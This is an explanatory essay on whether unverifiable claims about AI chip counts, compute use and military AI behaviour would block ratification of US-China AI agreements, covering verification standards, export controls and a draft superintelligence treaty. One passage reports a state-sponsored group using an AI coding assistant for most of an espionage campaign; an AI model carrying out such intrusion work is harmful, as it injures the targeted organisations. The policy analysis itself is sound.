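# How Unverifiable Claims About AI Compute and Deployments Affect the Ratification of AI Agreements

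## What ratification requires and which claims about AI are hard to check

Ratification is the act by which a state, usually after its legislature approves, becomes bound by a treaty it has signed. Arms-control treaties have often depended on whether each party could believe what the others reported about their forces. Parties to an agreement limiting AI would similarly have to judge each other's statements about compute (the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, measured in chips or in operations performed) and about how military AI systems behave in service. Doubts about those statements may lead a government not to sign or a legislature not to approve. No agreement that limits compute or military AI appears to have reached a ratification vote anywhere, so any account of how doubt would affect such a vote is an inference from the history of arms control.

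Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". The US government now uses this term for AI in general, though its usual technical meaning is a system far more capable than any person.

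Bessent gave a broad version of the commitment, in which humans take part in any military decision that SI makes, and a narrow one, in which no major military operation starts without a human. An air-defence battery that fires on incoming missiles by itself would break the broad version but probably not the narrow one. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so there is no text to settle which version the presidents meant. Reuters' summary of the Chinese account, in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), says that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, but none of the four points in the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S.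 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

International law allows oral agreements, but a legislature needs a text to vote on. The November understanding has no such text, so there is nothing to ratify, and the two governments have announced no way to check whether either is keeping it.

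### From negotiation to ratification

After negotiators settle a treaty's text, representatives of the states sign it. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The government then seeks any approval its constitution requires and ratifies the treaty by exchanging formal instruments with the other party or depositing one with an agreed keeper. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, often a set number of ratifications.

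In the United States, the president submits a treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee normally considers it first. Two-thirds of the senators present must then vote for a resolution of advice and consent, so if all 100 are present, 34 can block the treaty. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president makes the final decision to ratify. A treaty that lacks enough support may never come to a vote, since it can stay before the Senate for decades. Doubt about the other side can therefore end an agreement without a recorded vote.

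China's constitution gives the decision to ratify to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. A majority of the committee's members suffices, and in practice the Communist Party's leadership decides before the vote. In Russia, arms-control treaties require a federal law. The State Duma, the lower house, passes it, and the Federation Council, the upper house, considers it before the president ratifies the treaty. Neither legislature is likely to block a treaty that its president wants. Their governments can be as suspicious as American senators, but they would show it earlier, by refusing to sign or to admit inspectors.

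In the European Union, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, authorises the negotiation, signing and conclusion of agreements. The European Parliament must consent to several classes of agreement, including those in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council, but it has no vote on agreements that deal only with foreign and security policy. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. A compute limit that affected the single market would probably need the Parliament's consent, while a limit on military AI would go mainly to the member states, which each have their own procedure.

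### What US law demands of an arms limit

A president who expects the Senate to reject a treaty might prefer another route, but federal law limits the options. Section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code, which originated in the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, bars officials from obliging the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless they use the treaty power or Congress passes a law authorising it. A law needs a majority in each chamber rather than two-thirds of the Senate. President Nixon used the second route in 1972 for the Interim Agreement on strategic missiles, which Congress approved by joint resolution.

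It is unsettled how far the section applies to AI. A promise never to field weapons that choose their own targets would limit armaments on any ordinary reading. A cap on chips in commercial data centres is harder to classify, because those chips are not armaments but could be used to train a targeting system for the air force. The case for requiring a treaty or a statute would be much stronger if the cap also covered the Pentagon's own computing.

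Section 2577 of the same title requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress, on a timely basis or when a relevant committee asks, on how well the United States can verify each part of an arms-control agreement it has concluded. Once an agreement is in force, the Secretary must also report any significant loss in that ability. In these assessments, the Secretary must assume that the other party could use every means of concealment that the agreement does not expressly forbid, and that it could change its standard practices to frustrate verification. If an AI agreement did not prohibit scattering chips among small unmarked buildings, the Secretary would have to treat this as possible, even without signs of it. The section does not set a minimum standard for verifiability, so senators decide for themselves how much uncertainty they will accept.

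Besides treaties, the United States makes executive agreements, which bind it under international law without a two-thirds vote. Some rest on an act of Congress and others on the president's own powers. It also makes political understandings, which create no legal duty. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive to send Congress the texts of its international agreements and, since 2023, of significant non-binding instruments, but it doesn't require Congress's approval. A president can make a political understanding quickly, and the next president can drop it just as quickly. The November understanding is of this kind, as is its 2024 predecessor, in which the two countries affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (War on the Rocks, 2026).

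### Claims about chips, their use and military behaviour

The possible conclusions of a verification assessment depend on the kind of claim a party makes. A state may declare how many chips it has, what it uses them for, or how its deployed military systems behave, and outsiders can observe each of these to a different degree.

The number of chips is the most visible of these quantities. Satellites can photograph the large halls, cooling equipment and heavy grid connections that large data centres need. An analyst can estimate from the power supply how many chips a site could run, but the photographs don't show how many it is running. Chips also differ in speed, so a useful count converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. To do this, the analyst has to know which chip models are inside.

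Sales records help verify claims about imported chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, and that China's own chip-making was "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. Sellers can count orders, but his judgement about domestic production is an estimate, because chips that China makes for itself never pass through an American export office. Trump said at a briefing the same day that if the United States would not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make them themselves, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

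Renting makes the count harder still. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A declaration is a state's formal statement to the other parties of what it owns or does. It could be accurate about every chip on national soil and still leave out much of the compute that the state's companies use. It could also omit hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that the state has chosen not to declare.

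It is harder to verify how AI chips are used than how many there are. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one, or forecast the weather. An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP (arithmetic operations). From outside the site, an observer can track power draw, heat, and perhaps the volume of network traffic, which may suggest that a large job is running. These signals do not show how many operations a run used or whether the owner split a forbidden run among several sites. To check that, an inspector needs records from inside the data centre, which also holds the operator's trade secrets and possibly its government's military secrets.

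Outsiders have the least evidence for checking claims about deployed military systems, such as the commitment Bessent announced. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Watching a drone in combat rarely reveals which kind it is, because an observer sees the strike but not the decisions that led to it. A demonstration shows only how one version of the software behaved that day. Even a complete log could be misleading if the operator approved every recommendation without time to think. Human approval would mean least when forces are trying to decide faster than their adversaries, which is why China's armed forces want AI, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. Liao also told VOA that unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans, commanders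 under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

With any of these claims, a government may be telling the truth and still be unable to prove it. If it hides a data centre, a satellite image, a defector or a customs record may expose the lie. But if it has hidden nothing, it can open every site on its list and its rival can still suspect that there is another.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose senators think there is a 20% chance that the other side has a secret data centre, and inspectors search for one and find nothing. If the inspectors' methods would find a real site half the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance of a secret site falls only to about 11% (0.10 divided by 0.90). If their methods would find one 95% of the time, the chance falls to just over 1%. The other side may have been equally truthful in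 both cases, but the senators' estimate falls further in the second because the search was more likely to find a real site. An honest state can make the search more effective only by accepting more intrusion.

### Monitoring, verification and Nitze's standard

American practice distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting evidence about what a party does. Much of it relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, and these need no help from the other side. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. For example, an analyst who reports that a new server hall draws 100 megawatts is monitoring. Concluding that the hall puts its owner over an agreed cap is verification, and that conclusion also depends on the wording of the cap and on politics.

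The standard that American officials have used most to judge whether evidence of compliance is good enough came from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, during the Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Nitze considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit of it. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that a verification regime should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even those that pose no immediate risk.

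Under Nitze's formulation, a treaty could pass even if a party could get away with a small breach, provided the breach gave no real advantage. Applying this test to AI requires knowing how large a violation matters and how long a response takes, and governments have settled neither. Planners could argue about how many extra missile launchers would change the outcome of a war, but there is no accepted figure for how many undeclared H100-equivalents would do so, and any figure would shift as software gets more out of each chip. If a forbidden training run takes three months, inspectors who visit every six months could arrive after it has ended, when the owner can already copy and move the resulting file. A false claim about a weapon's autonomy might not be discovered until the weapon is first used in a strike.

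### The agreements that exist

The US-China arrangements so far avoid these problems because they limit nothing. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a bilateral channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The two governments' texts already differ in small ways. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the American text as describing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese text as describing an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in" November. The difference in name is harmless in a forum for talks, but the parties to a treaty would need a single definition of what they were limiting.

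The White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify a message, or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent later said the channel was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

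War on the Rocks classed the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. It also observed that they have no verification or enforcement mechanism. Such measures can still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But they are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. States find such measures easy to join partly because they can leave without difficulty, and because a state that gives up no weapons loses little if its rival cheats.

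One binding treaty on AI is open to ratification, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The convention cannot serve as a precedent for arms limits on AI, because Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. It also sets no limit on compute, so a parliament can approve it without knowing how many chips other parties own. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets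 without further human action once activated, produced a decision in November 2026 but no treaty for legislatures to consider.

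## The case for refusing agreements that cannot be verified

One response to these gaps is to refuse any limit that a rival could break in secret. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They also want the United States to stop seeking limits with China and to deny it the means of building advanced AI. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the essay in July 2026, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

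### From general-purpose technology to refusal

Arms-control treaties usually count a type of weapon and cap it. Dodge and Hochberg consider it a category error to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon. In their view, countries compete over its inputs: chips, the factories that make them, skilled engineers and electricity. A government that gives up data centres loses their use to the civilian economy as well as military strength, whereas one that gives up a missile silo loses only military strength, because a silo has no civilian use.

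A single AI model can also switch between lawful and hostile work. Dodge and Hochberg describe one that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also cite a real case, which the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. An inspector who counted chips before and after the campaign would have learned nothing about it. But it did leave traces for Anthropic, which could see how customers were using its model.

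This point weighs most against treaties that ban particular uses. A cap on the number of chips applies whatever the chips are doing, so inspectors would not need to know how they are used. Governments also do not have to give up on rules because AI is a general-purpose technology. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, also describe traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. But they propose other models, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

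Dodge and Hochberg's main political claim is that the two sides would not comply equally. American companies would more or less obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it. In China, they argue, politics comes before law, so the Communist Party could sign a limit and then make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They accuse Beijing of already treating trade agreements this way, by taking access to foreign markets while protecting its own. The side that complied would also fall behind in knowledge, because it would stop working on the restricted systems while the other side kept learning about them.

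Opponents of unverifiable agreements add that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind, both in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, put the American lead at only "six to nine months" in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Suppose the lead is eight months and both countries agree to pause for a year. If both comply, the lead is still eight months at the end. If China secretly continues at its old pace, it finishes four months ahead. A pause therefore helps the side that is behind only if it cheats, and good verification would remove that gain. But under a shared cap on the size of training runs, China could reach the cap without breaking any rule, and the American lead in the size of such runs would disappear even with perfect verification.

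Dodge and Hochberg also expect international cooperation to spread the technology it is supposed to govern. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of what was shared later reached weapons programmes. They put the chance of a treaty really limiting the most advanced work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

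### Gray's thesis and the record of violations

This argument follows an older one by the strategist Colin Gray. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), he argued that the states most likely to fight each other have the greatest need for limits on weapons, but their hostility stops them from agreeing on any limit that matters. Friendly states could agree easily but would gain little, because they were not going to fight anyway. If Gray is right, better inspection would not remove the hostility that prevents agreement. Dodge and Hochberg say that Washington and Beijing want different world orders and that AI is a way to achieve them, so neither would give up an advantage in AI for long.

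Gray's claim is hard to test. Washington and Moscow were rivals when they signed the Interim Agreement in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, which seems to count against it. A follower of Gray can reply that any agreement two rivals sign must have restricted nothing important, but then no treaty could ever count as a counterexample. Peczeli (2024), in *The Washington Quarterly*, observes that arms control has always included elements of competition. If so, rivalry alone cannot show that an agreement must fail, because a state may sign one to compete on better terms.

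Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases are mainly about enforcement. They write that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was breaking the limits on its armed forces but lacked the political will to respond. They also say that the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a very poor record of keeping arms-control treaties, and they cite a 2025 State Department compliance report for examples. American officials had therefore detected at least those violations, though the record may understate the cheating because it omits breaches that nobody discovered. Paul Nitze's standard requires detection in time to respond, and Versailles failed because nobody responded. A senator who takes the case seriously would ask whether the United States would find a secret Chinese data centre and what it would do after finding one.

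### Which objections better verification could answer

American officials and legislators have expressed similar doubts, though not all are about verification. A useful test for identifying those that are is whether the speaker would accept a limit if inspectors were certain to catch any cheating.

Sacks came close to objecting on verification grounds alone in September 2026. He told Fox News that, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, nobody could check whether China honoured a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In May, he had thought talks on common interests worthwhile, if limited. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported that he then cited the 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear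 weapons as a success. Nobody can verify that understanding either, but the two statements are consistent if Sacks wants proof only for promises that would slow American companies down.

Bessent made a similar distinction in November. While preparing a dialogue with China, he told an audience in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. After the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race but that the promise of human control over military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

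Distrust of China in the Senate does not follow party lines. In May, Semafor's *Debatable* collected senators' views on the planned talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was open to them but wanted details, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them. These views were only about talks, and a senator who is wary of talks would probably ask for more before approving a treaty, which would need up to 67 votes. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators called on Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi on standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With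 Xi Jinping*.

Other objections would remain even if inspection were perfect. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Sacks called the fear that AI could harm people "a panic" in a September 2026 interview, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frudd reported that Trump has also said he and Xi both want "moderate regulations", provided they do not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". His opposition may therefore depend on what a limit would cost.

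Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can verify a limit on AI, and that going as fast as possible is the only plausible way to keep the American military lead. Someone who holds the second view has no reason to approve a treaty limiting AI, however good its inspections are. Since 34 senators can block a treaty, the effect of better verification on a vote would depend on how many opponents object only to the risk of cheating. No public count of these opponents appears to exist.

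### Export controls as the alternative

Dodge and Hochberg would deny China advanced AI technology instead of seeking an agreement with it. The United States and its allies hold most of the bottlenecks in AI hardware, including chip designs and the tools for making advanced chips, so Washington can refuse to sell these without needing any promise from China. They call for strict controls on hardware, software, rented computing and the movement of skilled people, covering Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. They cite estimates that the bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years, with ten achievable only under good policy.

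A seller that refuses to sell still needs to know where its chips end up and who uses them, even though it does not need the buyer's word. Dodge and Hochberg document how often sellers lack this knowledge. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, alleging that they had misrepresented the destination to the manufacturers. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg present such cases as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the cases are also evidence against the policy they prefer.

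The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November shows how much a government has to know to deny access to computing power. Since 2023 American rules had barred the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explained. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported. Data centres that share a workload count as one. An operator that begins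 renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission even for chips it already owns.

Suppliers therefore have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. A treaty inspector would need much of the same information. Under the rule, a buyer's failure to provide enough information to verify compliance counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier can withhold the goods from a buyer that refuses to answer, while an inspector can only report the refusal. But the supplier's leverage is limited to American technology, so operators of Chinese data centres filled with Chinese chips have no reason to answer.

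Enforcement can be slow even when another government helps. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting chips. Its agents visited the company with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. When the government published its account of the case in November 2026, it announced no charges against the company, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

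Washington can also loosen its own controls. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case over smuggled H100 and H200 chips on the same day that Trump said he would let selected Chinese customers buy the H200, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. The new rule restricting remote access to advanced chips may also face legal challenges. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

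Dodge and Hochberg reasonably reply that if China evades export controls, it gets some chips it should not have, but it pays more for them and the United States remains free to build, whereas if China evades a treaty, the United States has also given something up. This is a reason to prefer controls to a weak treaty, but it does not rule out having both. Cantwell has called for a formal agreement with China and has also criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wants to keep the chip restrictions and to cooperate with China on the pace of development.

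### Unequal compliance when inspectors can count chips

Dodge and Hochberg write that inspections and ceilings cannot work for GPU-hours (each is one AI chip running for one hour), model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), engineers or electricity. This is an empirical claim, but they offer no measurements to support it. They disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the essay containing this claim, and that they edited it. The claim may still be right, but it needs support from other sources.

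The claim is much stronger for some items on the list than for others. Nobody can inspect what an engineer knows, and a model's weights are easy to copy. Electricity use is easier to observe, because satellites can photograph grid connections. Governments have also begun to regulate the quantities that the essay calls unsuitable for ceilings. The November rule sets a numerical threshold for processing power, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Operators can lie in these disclosures, so the rules show only that officials think the quantities can be measured.

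The argument from unequal compliance does not depend on this claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without inspections China would break a chip limit with a probability of 50% and the United States with a probability of 5%, a gap of 45 percentage points. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten, the chance of an undetected violation falls to 5% for China and 0.5% for the United States. The gap shrinks to 4.5 points, but China is still ten times as likely to cheat undetected. Fear of discovery might deter some cheating and narrow the gap further. Nitze's standard depends on whether the violations that inspectors miss would be large enough to give a military advantage.

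The size of the gap is open to dispute. Dodge and Hochberg infer that Beijing "intends to cheat" from its political system and its conduct in trade, but they cite no evidence of a plan to break an AI agreement. American compliance is imperfect too. The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in the smuggling case of December 2025. The rule of law led to a prosecution in that case but did not prevent the violation.

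China also has doubts about American compliance. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies", according to the Associated Press. If Chinese leaders share that view, they will want evidence about American data centres before they accept a limit, as senators will about Chinese ones.

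## The case that verification can be made good enough to ratify

Supporters of an agreement argue that inspectors could give both governments enough of this evidence. They apply Nitze's standard, which tolerates small breaches, and say that significant cheating in AI takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Supporters of verification would use these bottlenecks to count everyone's chips, rather than to deny chips to China as Dodge and Hochberg would. China is now developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese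 factories.

### Physical access in place of new technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance, assuming either might use state resources to cheat. Many of the best tools are not ready. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the location. Existing chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

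Inspectors could do much of the same job without new technology. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. If nobody could tell what the chips were doing, the operator could switch them off and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Governments could therefore make up for missing technology by accepting intrusive inspections or idle chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, although most of the methods they describe need years of research.

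The argument works best for sites that inspectors already know about. Cameras in a declared data centre cannot reveal an undeclared one, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. They also assume "substantial political will" from the start, so their argument shows that governments willing to admit foreign inspectors could have useful verification soon, but not that any government would be willing.

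### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Scher later helped write a full draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments, so neither would have to rely on the body's judgement.

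The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after showing their code and data to the technical body and getting written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are low, since OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is a usable substitute because it corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps" (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024).

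Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. This figure follows from the training limits. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold but would find a banned run impractical. Someone could still link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI has since added a memory limit to make this more expensive, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

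Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into shared sites and use them remotely. The draft allows an exception for sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated methods. That weakens the case for using physical access in place of technology, because the sites a rival would most want to inspect would depend most on automated methods that are still immature.

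### What a state would declare before and after ratification

Each party would have to submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. But the first register is due 120 days after the treaty enters into force, so U.S. senators would have to vote, and China's leaders would have to ratify, before seeing the other country's most important declaration.

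Before ratifying, the two sides could argue only about what they had learned by other means. Scher and colleagues recommend that states use their intelligence services beforehand to estimate where each other's clusters are. They also describe an earlier stage of cooperation in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on the locations and capacities of data centres that run high-consequence AI systems. If China's report left out a large site that American satellites had photographed, senators could demand an explanation before the vote. They could not yet dispute the number of chips inside a building, and they would know little about small clusters.

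Negotiators could fix the timing by making the first register part of the signed text, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile data in 1987. None of the draft's 15 articles explains how states would ratify it or what would bring it into force. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, says its drafters are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law".

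The 120-day deadline is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' own estimates. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 only by the second year. Even an honest government would therefore probably submit an incomplete first register, and its rival would have to guess whether the gaps came from delay or concealment. Scher and colleagues mention staggering the deadlines, with the largest sites first, but warn that this could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

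### Challenges and the response to suspected violations

A party that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The other party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first party could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year, by inspectors both sides had approved.

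The Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States can each veto inspections on their own soil. The drafters took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it. A senator worried about hidden Chinese data centres would probably object to the veto, but removing it would also expose American sites to inspections that the United States opposed.

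The Council also needs consensus to decide whether a party has broken the treaty. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If the accused state blocked that finding, each of the others could still act on its own. Any party could take what the draft calls protective actions if there were "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The other parties would agree not to retaliate against an action that met the treaty's conditions.

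This partly answers Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that governments detect violations and then do nothing, since the treaty would authorise a response in advance. But it would give China the same right to attack an American data centre on evidence that Beijing found credible. To leave the treaty, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Both provisions might lead senators who were satisfied with the treaty's inspections to vote against it.

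### Thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Other proposals would allow much more training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that four would ban training above a set amount of compute. The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, set the highest limit, 10^27, and would require licences from 10^25.

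The limit determines how large a secret site inspectors have to find. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would take to reach each limit. The figures for 10^24 come from Scher and colleagues, and the rest are multiples of them.

| Ban above | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
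| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

With a ban at 10^27, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would hardly matter, and inspectors could concentrate on sites with close to 100,000 chips. With a ban at 10^24, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete an illegal run in under two weeks, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips. A lower limit weakens the other parts of verification less, because they concern chips that inspectors already know about.

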